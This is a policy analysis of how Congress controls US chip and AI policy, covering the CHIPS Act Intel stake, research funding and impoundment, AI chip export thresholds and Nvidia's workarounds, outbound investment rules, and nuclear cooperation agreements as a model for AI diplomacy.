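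The court has scheduled a hearing for December 10, 2026, in a case that Intel wants it to dismiss. A judge could decide the case on the duties of company directors without ruling on what the CHIPS Act allows. Intel warned investors in 2025 that a court, Congress or a later administration might find the deal unauthorized or void.

The shares have been a good, if erratic, investment. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) puts their value at about $61 billion at Intel's record closing price in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November. The profit may make Congress less eager to reverse the deal, though it does not make the deal lawful.

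### Natcast and the research money

Three days after the Intel agreement, Lutnick moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, a non-profit that the Biden administration had chosen to run a national centre for chip research. Congress had told Commerce to establish the centre and run it as a consortium of government and industry, but had not specified which organization should operate it or in what legal form.

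Commerce argued that the previous administration had created Natcast illegally. Under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, an agency may set up or acquire a corporation to act as an agency only if a law specifically authorizes it. Harrell discusses the same act as a possible obstacle to the Intel deal, but he thinks the government would answer that it holds a minority of Intel's shares and does not use the company as an agency. That distinction is reasonable, but within one week the department read its powers narrowly to cancel Natcast and broadly to buy part of Intel.

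The research money stayed with the Commerce Department, which began to spend some of it differently. In December 2025 the department announced up to $150 million for xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chipmaking, in return for a stake in the company. The amount and general purpose that Congress had set for the research money stayed the same, but the recipients and terms changed almost completely.

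### Research that Congress authorized but did not fund

The "Science" part of the Act shows how little an authorization binds Congress itself. About $174 billion of the Act's roughly $280 billion was for public research, and nearly all of that was permission to spend in later years. The largest authorization was for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, including research on AI.

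| Fiscal year | Authorized for NSF | Appropriated | Share provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.9 billion | $9.9 billion | 83% |
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion | 58% |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.1 billion | 54% |
| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.75 billion | 49% |

Over four years Congress provided about $25 billion less than it had authorized. The chip factories did much better because Congress promised and appropriated their money in the same act.

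### When the President withholds the money

Even an appropriation does not guarantee that an agency will spend the money. After President Nixon withheld appropriated funds on a large scale, a practice known as impoundment, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. Under the Act, a president who wants to cancel funding may ask Congress for approval and withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session. If Congress does not approve, he must release it. He may delay spending for a few other reasons, such as saving money through greater efficiency, but not because he dislikes the programme.

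GAO, Congress's audit office, investigates violations of the 1974 act. In August 2025 it found that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had broken the act by cancelling grants and holding up new ones. GAO can sue to have money released, but it did so only once in the act's first fifty years.

Researchers and universities that sued have had mixed results. In August 2025 the Supreme Court allowed NIH to stop paying about $783 million in grants while a lawsuit continued, because claims for money under a grant probably belong in a separate court that hears contract disputes. A month later the justices let the administration hold back $4 billion in foreign aid that was about to expire. They thought private groups probably could not sue to enforce the impoundment law in that way. That limit on lawsuits would matter just as much for science funding.

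Universities did win a case about overhead, the part of a grant that pays for expenses such as buildings and administration. NIH had tried to cap these payments at 15 percent of a grant's direct costs. But since 2018 Congress had included a clause in NIH's annual funding law barring the agency from changing how it calculated overhead, and a federal appeals court ruled against the cap in January 2026. The clause was short and specific, and it protected institutions with enough money at stake to sue.

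The administration paid Intel faster than the contract required and found new uses for the research funds it recovered from Natcast. Neither action was a simple impoundment, because the administration did not try to keep the money in the Treasury. The 1974 act offers little protection against an administration that spends all the money but changes what the public gets for it.

### Federal investment in AI

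The government's AI investments of 2025 and 2026 have a similar mix of legal foundations. Some rest on statutes that name AI, some on executive orders, and others on deals that officials negotiated under broad powers.

| Investment | Legal basis | What Congress decided about AI |
|---|---|---|
| NSF's AI research institutes | A 2020 statute on AI research, with annual appropriations | The purpose of the institutes and who may apply |
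| AI models for science at the Energy Department's laboratories | The budget law of July 2025 | A sum of $150 million and its purpose |
| The Genesis Mission, a larger AI programme at the same laboratories | An executive order of November 2025 | Nothing specific; the order relies on available appropriations |
| Financial support for data centres | An executive order of July 2025 | Nothing specific; support has to come from existing programmes |
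| Contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers | Negotiations under the military's general contracting powers | Nothing about the companies or their models |
| The stakes in Intel and xLight | Negotiations under the CHIPS Act | The total for chips, but no terms for equity |

An executive order can direct an agency to use powers and money it already has, but it cannot create new powers or funding. The order on data centres told the Secretary of Commerce to start an initiative that could include loans, grants and tax incentives. The AI Now Institute's *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach* argues that Congress can use its control over spending to attach conditions to all of this support, or forbid it. That is correct, but until Congress acts, an administration can often find a statute broad enough for its purpose. In November 2025,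 for example, the Energy Department used its general lending powers to lend $1 billion for restarting a Pennsylvania nuclear reactor that will supply power for Microsoft's data centres.

Equity deals are spreading too. The Council on Foreign Relations article counts about 30 across the government and describes a new defense unit meant to arrange deals worth up to $200 billion. Its author, a former Pentagon official, does not object to public ownership in vital industries, but she wants Congress to define when the government may take a stake and to outlaw conflicts of interest. Some senators objected instead, in a letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), that Intel had received billions "with no meaningful strings attached".

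### How far the spending law bound the executive

The CHIPS Act bound two administrations most firmly where Congress stated an amount or a prohibition. Commerce could not spend the factory money on something else, and even Intel's unusually generous new contract kept the limits on China. Congress had much less control over the results of the spending. It could require a completion date, but it could not know in 2022 which date would be realistic for a factory in Ohio, so it had to rely on the Secretary to set and enforce one.

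Congress required GAO to review the programme every two years and the Commerce Department's inspector general to audit whether companies kept their promises to workers. But the audit is not due until about the end of 2028, more than three years after Commerce released Intel from most of its conditions. An AI investment law could require the department to report to Congress before changing a major contract, just as the CHIPS Act requires notice before a grant of more than $10 million.

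As a simpler protection against deals like Intel's, Harrell suggests that Congress add a sentence to its appropriations laws barring agencies from using the money to buy shares, or from demanding shares as a condition of payment, unless a statute specifically allows it. A similar clause stopped the cap on research overhead. Such a sentence would work less well for conditions that need judgment, such as whether a subsidized data centre gives university researchers a fair share of its computing time. Congress could reserve 20 percent of the time for them in the statute, but officials would still have to decide who qualifies and check that the company delivers it.

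## Chip exports and investment in Chinese AI: who sets the technical limits

The 28-nanometre limit in the CHIPS Act applies only to companies that take federal money. Sales of advanced AI chips to China are governed by another law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress set no technical limits for chips in that law and left them to BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency. Since 2022 BIS has restricted AI chips by numerical limits, and Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, has built products that fall just under them. Congress is now close to passing its own limits.

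### What Congress delegated in 2018

The Act covers "dual-use" goods, software and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. BIS keeps a list of items that need a license for export to certain destinations, and a separate Entity List of foreign organizations that American companies need a license to supply. A company may also need a license to resell an American chip from one foreign country to another, and sometimes to sell a foreign chip made with American equipment.

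Congress gave only general guidance on when to use this power. According to the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* (2019), the government should restrict exports only after fully considering the effect on the American economy. It should do so only as far as necessary to control items that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country and so harm national security, or to "further significantly the foreign policy of the United States". A court would very probably find an intelligible principle in this guidance.

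The Act also exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. BIS doesn't have to publish a draft rule or take comments, and companies cannot sue under that law to have a rule set aside as arbitrary, though they can still bring constitutional claims. Before changing the regulations, the President must explain the proposed changes to one committee in each chamber, but doesn't need either committee's approval.

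Earlier export control laws expired unless Congress renewed them. The last one lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force for 17 years by declaring a national emergency under the 1977 law that President Trump later used for tariffs. The 2018 Act has no expiry date (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). That gave the controls a firmer legal basis, but it removed a regular occasion for Congress to reconsider them.

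### How to calculate a chip limit

The main measure is "total processing performance", or TPP, which BIS adopted in a rule that the Federal Register (2023) published in October 2023. The formula is short:

> TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

A chip can do more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones. To make the results comparable, BIS multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, and it uses whichever length gives the highest score. Tom's Hardware lists 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second for Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and 296 trillion for the H20, which Nvidia designed for China. The H100 scores 1,980 × 8 = 15,840, and the H20 scores 296 × 8 = 2,368.

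BIS restricts any data centre chip that scores 4,800 or more. A company could get around that limit by selling several small chips in place of one large one, so BIS also divides a chip's score by its area in square millimetres to get its "performance density". It restricts chips that score at least 2,400 if their density is 1.6 or more, and chips that score at least 1,600 if their density is 3.2 or more. The H100 and the H20 use the same silicon die, which has an area of about 814 square millimetres.

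| | H100 | H20 | Lowest limit that would catch the H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 15,840 | 2,368 | 2,400 |
| Performance density | 19.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 4.0 | None in the 2023 rule |

The H20 stayed under the processing limit by 32 points, or 1.3 percent. (The think tank IFP describes the H100 as almost ten times over the limit because it compares the chip with the 1,600 line.)

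The table also shows that the formula left out memory speed. A language model has to read a huge quantity of data from the chip's memory to write each word of an answer, and the speed of that transfer often matters more than the speed of the arithmetic. The H20's memory is faster than the H100's. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (2023), Patel, Nishball and Xie reported that one of the new chips for China was more than 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. The H20 was much worse than the H100 for training new models, which takes more arithmetic. So the limit restricted something important, but it didn't cover everything that makes a chip useful for AI.

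### Three chips made to fit

The H20 was Nvidia's second response to the export controls. The original rule, of October 7, 2022, restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, told a House committee that officials had expected the rule to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017 (Allen 2025, *DeepSeek*). They assumed that Nvidia would need years to develop a chip that met one limit and exceeded the other.

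Nvidia created the A800, which it could legally sell in China, by altering A100 chips it had already made. Its chips contain tiny fuses that the company can blow after manufacture to work around defects. Nvidia blew fuses on the A100s to slow their connections from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, but left their processing power unchanged. It then made the H800 from the H100 in a similar way, and DeepSeek used H800s to train V3, the model underlying R1.

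| Chip | What Nvidia reduced | When BIS restricted it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Speed of connections between chips | October 2023 | 12 months after the 2022 rule |
| H800 | Speed of connections between chips | October 2023 | Nearly 7 months after sales began |
| H20 | Processing power | April 2025 | About 17 months after the first reports of the chip |

The H800 figure comes from IFP. Former officials told Allen that the government had recognized the problem by December 2022, so most of the first delay came after it knew. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 31, 2023, though that total includes other products. Nvidia had H20 samples ready about three weeks after BIS changed the formula.

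Congress had exempted BIS from slow rulemaking procedures, so they cannot explain these delays. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports complaints that BIS was slow to close workarounds, and notes that the agency also had to coordinate with allies whose companies make chips and chipmaking equipment. Advance signs of a new control can make matters worse, because Chinese companies stockpile whatever they expect to lose access to. Agencies can keep a technical limit up to date only if they have the staff to notice workarounds and political leaders who want to close them.

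In April 2025, without waiting for a better formula, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 chip in China. Such an order is harder to design around than a formula, but officials can withdraw it as quickly as they issue it.

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

The administration withdrew it in July. In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and a similar chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, on terms that gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds. In December the administration said it would also permit sales of Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processor and better memory. The H200 is almost seven times as powerful as the H20 by the BIS formula.

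BIS wrote the new policy into a rule in January 2026. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) recounts that officials would judge applications to sell the H200 case by case instead of presuming denial. Sellers had to certify that their Chinese customers screen users to keep out the military. Shipments of each chip to China could not exceed half of that chip's American sales. Even so, China could have bought nearly 900,000 chips of that class, about twice what its own factories were expected to make in 2026.

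David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued that having Chinese companies depend on American chips was better than giving Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations answered that no policy could permit these sales and still protect national security, because a seller cannot control a chip once it is in China. China's government has acted as if both men were partly right. It told companies not to buy the H20 and later to pause H200 orders, then approved some purchases, reportedly on condition that buyers also bought Chinese chips.

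The 2018 Act gives Congress little help in this dispute. It directs the executive to restrict exports only as far as necessary, so a company can object that a control goes too far, but nobody can easily object to a license as too generous. Officials also used the controls to bargain over other trade issues. In July 2025 BIS lifted license requirements for chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies.

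The payments have a weaker legal basis than the licenses. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in the 2018 Act Congress barred BIS from charging fees for export licenses. The Congressional Research Service raised both points about the 15 percent share. The administration has since moved to a 25 percent tariff on chips ultimately going to China, and critics question its legality too. As with Intel's shares, the company best placed to sue had agreed to the terms because it wanted something from the government.

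### Congress proposes its own numbers

Congress's first attempt to take back some control failed. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. The Senate passed it in 2025 as part of the defense bill, but negotiators dropped it after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to approve the AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored by the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast. A bipartisan group of senators introduced their own *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on April 30. Its definitions are as detailed as anything in the Clean Air Act.

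The senators' bill would forbid BIS to license "restricted" chips for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba. A chip is restricted if its TPP is 21,000 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is 21 or more. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,840 and a density of 19.5, falls just short of both tests. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would be restricted. BIS could license less powerful "covered" chips, such as the H200, only after giving two committees at least 30 days' notice, or 60 in the summer.

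The bill is also meant to prevent another A800. Any data centre chip that first went on the market after January 1, 2026 would be restricted if it met the much lower limits, starting at 4,800. Khawam concludes that chipmakers could no longer design around the rules. That is true of a new chip as powerful as the H200, but a new chip with exactly the H20's processing power and density would not meet any of the limits for restricted chips. It would count as covered because the bill, unlike the 2023 rule, sets a memory bandwidth limit of 1.4 terabytes per second, so BIS could still license it after notifying Congress.

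Congress would also bar BIS from changing either definition until 24 months after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race with China. After that, a change would need a majority vote of an interagency committee, 30 days' consultation with Congress and a finding that it would not harm national security. These rules are meant to stop the administration from loosening the limits, but they would also stop BIS from tightening them. BIS could probably still use its general powers under the 2018 Act against a chip that the new definitions missed.

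The temporary ban on covered chips is a weaker point in the bill. BIS would have to deny every application until 14 days after it delivered the strategy. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration that wanted to sell H200s could end the ban early by delivering the strategy quickly.

### Review or a ban

The notice requirement comes from the law on arms sales. Since 1976 the executive has had to tell Congress about major sales in advance, and Congress can block a sale by joint resolution. The House committee's version of the chip bill uses the same method. The President can veto such a resolution. Members have introduced roughly 300 of them on arms sales, and none has ultimately stopped a sale.

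The arms sales law has given Congress more influence than that record suggests. The State Department usually consults the committees privately first, and when a senior member objects, it generally holds back the formal notice until the two sides settle the matter. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who worked on export controls, thinks most of the law's influence comes from this informal stage. But the process depends on the administration's good will. In February 2025 the administration overrode an objection to $8 billion of arms sales to Israel, and Congress had no quick remedy. An administration that opposes the chip bill would have little reason to cooperate over chips.

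Khawam still sees a good argument for review rather than a ban for the most advanced chips. Legislators write a ban for the threat they see at the time, and it can stay in force through inertia after the threat has changed. The Clean Air Act's little-changed list of toxic pollutants supports this worry, but Nvidia would press Congress for relief, as the carmakers did. Unlike review, a ban also stops a sale when the President wants it to go ahead and Congress lacks the votes to override him.

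Some opponents say that either method would intrude on the President's power over foreign affairs, but this is not a strong objection. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and presidents control dual-use exports under statutes that Congress passed. Congress has also overruled an administration on technology exports before. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 1999, it reclassified commercial satellites as defense articles, which moved their licensing from the Commerce Department to the stricter State Department.

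### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

The chip bills are now part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 4, 2026 by 44 votes to 12, and the Senate committee followed on June 12 by 18 to 9, according to MeriTalk. In July members moved to add three export control measures, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate still had only its committee's text. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026) therefore compares those two versions.

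Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last person whose approval the chip measures needed. He gave it on December 3, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. All three measures are in it, as The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported the next day, and Congress was on track to pass it within days:

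- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Senate bill of April had no end date for its ban on the most powerful chips.
- The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling by making it possible to check where exported chips are.
- The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML.

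Congress had known about Nvidia's workarounds for years, but in early December members of both parties publicly confronted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing with hostile questions about whether the company had knowingly helped chips reach China. Menashi and Epstein's account of members' incentives fits this well. The hearing gave members a public reason to act, and using the defense bill meant they didn't need a separate fight for floor time.

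### Investment in Chinese AI

Export controls don't stop an American fund from paying for a Chinese laboratory's engineers. In August 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on outbound investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI. He relied on the 1977 emergency law, as presidents had for export controls after 2001. The Treasury Department's rule carrying out the order took effect on January 2, 2025.

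Treasury does not license investments. It bans some and requires investors to report others within 30 days of completing them. For chips, it borrowed BIS's performance limits. For AI, it set compute thresholds, which count the arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Chinese company's AI model | Treatment of the investment |
|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10^25 operations | Banned |
| Trained mainly on biological sequence data, with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
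| Trained with more than 10^23 operations, but below the lines for a ban | Reported to Treasury |

Treasury also bans investment in AI meant for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, whatever the amount of computation.

DeepSeek's V3 shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Researchers usually estimate six operations per parameter for each token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold for a ban. Unless another ban applied, an American investor could have financed the model that alarmed Washington in January 2025 and would only have had to report the investment. A threshold of 10^24 would have covered V3, along with many less capable models.

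Congress took longer to act on investment. It left restrictions out of the defense act for fiscal 2025 and asked the Defense Department only for a plan to monitor such investment, as Axios (2024) reported. A year later it passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act as part of the defense act for fiscal 2026, which the President signed on December 18, 2025, so the programme no longer depends on a declared emergency.

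| Subject | What Congress fixed | What it left to Treasury |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China with Hong Kong and Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela | How to identify companies with close ties to those countries |
| Technology | Advanced chips, AI, quantum technology, high-performance computing and hypersonic systems | The technical details, including compute thresholds |
| Treatment | A division between banned and reportable investments | The procedure for reports and the detailed conditions for exceptions |
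| Timing | Regulations within 450 days, or by March 13, 2027, after public comment | When to revise them after that |

For investment, Congress named the fields and left the technical thresholds to Treasury, while the chip bill would write the thresholds into law. The difference has more to do with trust in the executive than with technology. Treasury's rule had survived the change of president, so Congress had little reason to set the thresholds itself. On chips, the executive had used its discretion to permit sales that most members of the responsible House committee opposed.

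Treasury can also change its threshold more easily than Congress can amend a statute, but less easily than BIS can change an export control, because Treasury has to take comments on the new regulations and BIS would not have to. If the comments show that 10^25 is too high, Treasury can lower it before the deadline.

### What BIS can enforce

Enforcing any of these limits requires people who can find out where a chip went. Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal 2024 and about $235 million for 2026, to cover all dual-use exports, from machine tools to software. The larger sum is less than 3 percent of what Nvidia sold to China in the year before the H800 ban. BIS has roughly 500 to 600 staff. The ban on license fees prevents it from raising more money by billing exporters, as the banking regulator bills banks.

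Allen told the House committee that BIS had "grossly inadequate resources" and needed more money, more enforcement agents and better data analysis. He cited reporting by The Information on eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million in H100 chips. Some smugglers who learned of a coming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines, so that inspectors would find what they expected.

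Controls that depend on the buyer are particularly hard to enforce. Allen's sources told him that two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, legally bought American chipmaking tools after saying they would make only older chips. They then agreed to sell idle tools to SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, which was not allowed to buy them for its advanced factory. To stop such transfers, BIS would have needed to track individual machines between Chinese factories.

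A ban in a statute would spare BIS from judging applications for the most powerful chips, but would not by itself reduce smuggling. H200 licenses would take more work than they do now, because the April bill would require BIS to certify for each one that the buyer has not helped, does not help and will not help China's military or intelligence services, and to send Congress the analysis behind that finding. One likely buyer, Tencent, is on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. The bill would also give BIS 90 days to write security standards for American cloud companies that want to place chips abroad without individual licenses, but it would not fund either the certifications or the standards.

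Electronic location checks on chips, as called for in the Chip Security Act, could replace some inspections. BIS would still need staff to investigate chips that report from the wrong country or stop reporting.

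## Nuclear cooperation agreements and AI diplomacy: Congress and international cooperation

Congress has written rules for sharing dangerous technologies with other countries as well as for restricting their export. The most detailed rules for sharing are in section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. An American company cannot export a power reactor or its fuel unless the buyer's government has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Congress set the minimum terms of these agreements, divided the work among departments and gave itself time to object, but it has passed no comparable law for AI.

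### Nine conditions and a waiting period

Congress tightened the terms in 1978, four years after India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, describe the nine conditions that now apply. A partner without nuclear weapons must accept all of them:

1. Safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting, stay on whatever the United States supplies, even after the agreement ends.
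2. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated inspection body, applies safeguards to all the country's peaceful nuclear activities.
3. The partner uses nothing it receives for explosives or any other military purpose.
4. The United States may demand everything back if the partner tests a nuclear device or abandons its safeguards.
5. The partner passes nothing on without American consent.
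6. It protects the material from theft.
7. It does not enrich or reprocess the material without American consent. Both processes can make reactor fuel, and both can make material for a bomb.
8. It stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium only in places the United States has approved.
9. The same terms cover anything it builds with sensitive technology that the United States transferred.

Congress could be this specific partly because the physics doesn't change. As in 1978, commercial reactors generally use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent.

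The State Department negotiates each agreement, and the Energy Department must give technical help and agree to the result. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its views and later licenses the exports. The State Department also assesses in writing whether the agreement could help spread nuclear weapons, with a classified annex prepared in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. Finally, the President must determine in writing that the agreement will promote American security and not put it at unreasonable risk.

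Congress then has 90 days to review the agreement, 30 for consultation with the two foreign affairs committees and 60 for Congress as a whole. Only days of "continuous session" count, so days in a long recess are excluded. If a committee has not reported a resolution on the agreement after 45 days, the resolution goes to the full chamber anyway. The agreement can take effect after the 90 days unless Congress has enacted a law blocking it.

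The President may exempt an agreement from any of the nine conditions, but an exempted agreement can take effect only if Congress passes a law approving it. Every section 123 agreement now in force took effect as a non-exempt agreement.

### The veto that Congress lost

The 1978 version gave Congress more power. The two chambers could block an agreement by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President. Congress had put similar clauses, called legislative vetoes, into many other statutes. These vetoes made delegation less risky because Congress could hand over a power and still cancel individual decisions made under it.

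The Supreme Court ended this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and the Attorney General had suspended his deportation. The House overruled the suspension with a resolution of its own. The Court ruled 7–2 against the House. Its majority opinion held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by making law, which requires both chambers to pass a bill and present it to the President.

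Congress rewrote section 123 in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto, to stop an agreement. A majority in both chambers had been enough before, but now a President can save an agreement with the support of only 34 senators. Congress left some of the old legislative vetoes elsewhere in the Atomic Energy Act, including one over certain export licenses. The text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, carries notes that these should be read in light of *Chadha*.

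In the same 1985 law, Congress added the approval requirement for exempted agreements. The requirement is consistent with *Chadha* because Congress approves an agreement by passing an ordinary law. It also means the President has to find a majority for an exempted agreement, while opponents of other agreements need two-thirds to override a veto. If Congress wanted real control over AI agreements, this little-used clause would be a better model than the usual procedure.

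### Eighteen years of talks with Saudi Arabia

The agreement with Saudi Arabia shows how much the nine conditions leave open. The two governments signed a memorandum on nuclear energy in 2008, but talks stalled over two demands that are not among the nine. American negotiators wanted Saudi Arabia to give up enrichment and reprocessing, as the United Arab Emirates had done in 2009. They also wanted it to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for activities a country has not declared. The IAEA developed the protocol after discovering in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme.

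| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Memorandum of understanding |
| 2012 and 2018 | Formal negotiations |
| November 2025 | Framework announced; the administration reports to Congress that it will not require the Additional Protocol |
| July 16, 2026 | The President approves the text |
| July 20 and 22 | The two energy ministers sign |
| August 24 | The President sends the agreement to Congress |
| October 15 | Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduce a resolution of disapproval |
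| December 8 | The Senate blocks the resolution |

In the defense act for fiscal 2020, Congress tried to require new partners to have an Additional Protocol. The act barred the President from submitting the proliferation assessment for a partner without one, unless he first sent Congress a report explaining how the deal would serve national security and then waited 90 days. The administration sent its report in November 2025.

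The final U.S.-Saudi agreement allows a path to uranium enrichment. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal, the two governments will first study the question for two years. They could then agree to enrichment up to 5 percent, and up to 20 percent after a second study. In place of the Additional Protocol, a bilateral agreement gives the IAEA extra access only to sites where the two countries cooperate. Two side letters remain secret. Marco Rubio, who co-signed the memorandum accompanying the agreement as Secretary of State, had earlier sponsored a Senate bill that would have required Saudi Arabia to forgo enrichment and adopt the Additional Protocol.

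The Senate rejected the resolution of disapproval by 50 votes to 49 (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). Three Republicans and every Democrat present voted for it. Chris Murphy, a Democrat, was absent after a stroke, but his vote would only have produced a tie. If it had passed, the resolution would still have gone to the House and then to the President, who had negotiated the deal. AGSI had expected the agreement to enter into force later in December (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). If the review had run past the end of this Congress in early January, its count of days would have restarted under Democratic majorities.

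Not every agreement takes so long. Thailand signed a new one on January 14, 2025, and it entered into force on July 9.

### What Congress can require

Congress can also put conditions on exports under an agreement, which is probably a better means of control than a resolution of disapproval. In 1985 Congress approved an agreement with China but barred export licenses under it until the President certified that China would use the exports peacefully. It suspended cooperation after the Tiananmen Square crackdown. President Clinton made the certification in January 1998, so American reactor exports had to wait more than twelve years after Congress approved the agreement. The next Congress could put similar conditions on exports to Saudi Arabia, although that too would need the President's signature, a veto override or a place in a bill he would be unwilling to veto.

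Congress can also demand information, but general wording works poorly. Since 2008 the President has had to keep the two committees "fully and currently informed" of nuclear negotiations. GAO's *U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation* (2020) found that the committees apparently received no briefing for more than a year after the formal talks of March 2018. Staff sometimes learned of developments from outsiders, and senators had to hold up nominations to get answers. GAO suggested that Congress amend the act to require regular briefings. An AI statute could require them from the start and specify when they must occur and what officials must disclose.

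Congress's control of spending is powerful, but its limits are disputed. In 2011 Congress barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral dealings with China. The office met Chinese officials anyway. The Justice Department concluded that Congress could not use a spending ban to stop diplomacy, while GAO concluded that the office had broken the law. Congress would have a stronger legal case for barring an agency from sharing test methods or computing time with China, because such sharing is more a government programme than a negotiation.

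### What only the President can do

The Constitution lets the President make treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, but most international agreements now take other forms. Section 123 agreements are "congressional-executive agreements", which rest on a statute and need no two-thirds vote. A President can also make an agreement on his own constitutional authority, or sign a political commitment that is not legally binding. Neither lets him spend money that Congress has not appropriated or impose new duties on American AI developers.

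Supporters of presidential power often cite *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Congress had let President Franklin Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war. An arms company accused of selling machine guns to Bolivia argued that Congress had delegated too much power. The Supreme Court had struck down two domestic delegations on that ground the year before, but it upheld this one. It held that Congress may leave the President more discretion in foreign affairs than in domestic ones, and called him the nation's "sole organ" in foreign relations.

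That phrase went further than the case required, because Roosevelt was using a power Congress had given him, as the Court noted in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). In that case, Congress had told the State Department to let Americans born in Jerusalem list "Israel" as their birthplace in their passports. Presidents refused, because American policy then recognized no country's sovereignty over the city. The Court ruled six to three that the President alone decides which governments and borders the United States recognizes, and that Congress cannot make him contradict his own decision. But it did not give him unlimited power over foreign affairs, and it stressed that Congress still makes the laws.

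Together the cases leave Congress a good deal of room. It can decide what American companies may export, what agencies may spend, and which promises an agreement must include before cooperation begins, though it cannot conduct negotiations or recognize a government. *Zivotofsky* would be a weak basis for challenging an AI law that required a partner country to protect model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

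No American law can force another country to accept those terms. Saudi Arabia held out for more than a decade and had invited bids from other suppliers. Supporters of the deal told the Senate that the kingdom would otherwise turn to China. The Arms Control Association doubts this, since China and Russia had not supplied enrichment technology either. A condition works only while the partner wants American technology more than it dislikes the condition. Concessions can also spread to other countries. The Emirates' agreement allows them to seek new terms if another Middle Eastern state gets a better deal (Krakoff 2026, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*).

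### AI cooperation without a section 123

Governments cooperate on testing AI under much looser arrangements than nuclear cooperation agreements. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. To find out whether different laboratories could get comparable results, American, British and Singaporean specialists led a trial in which members tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, on knowledge, false answers and performance in several languages.

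CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, took over the American seat in the international network of AI safety institutes when it replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. The network dropped "safety" from its name that December and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members exchange methods and run joint exercises, but they have no power to inspect a developer or stop a model's release.

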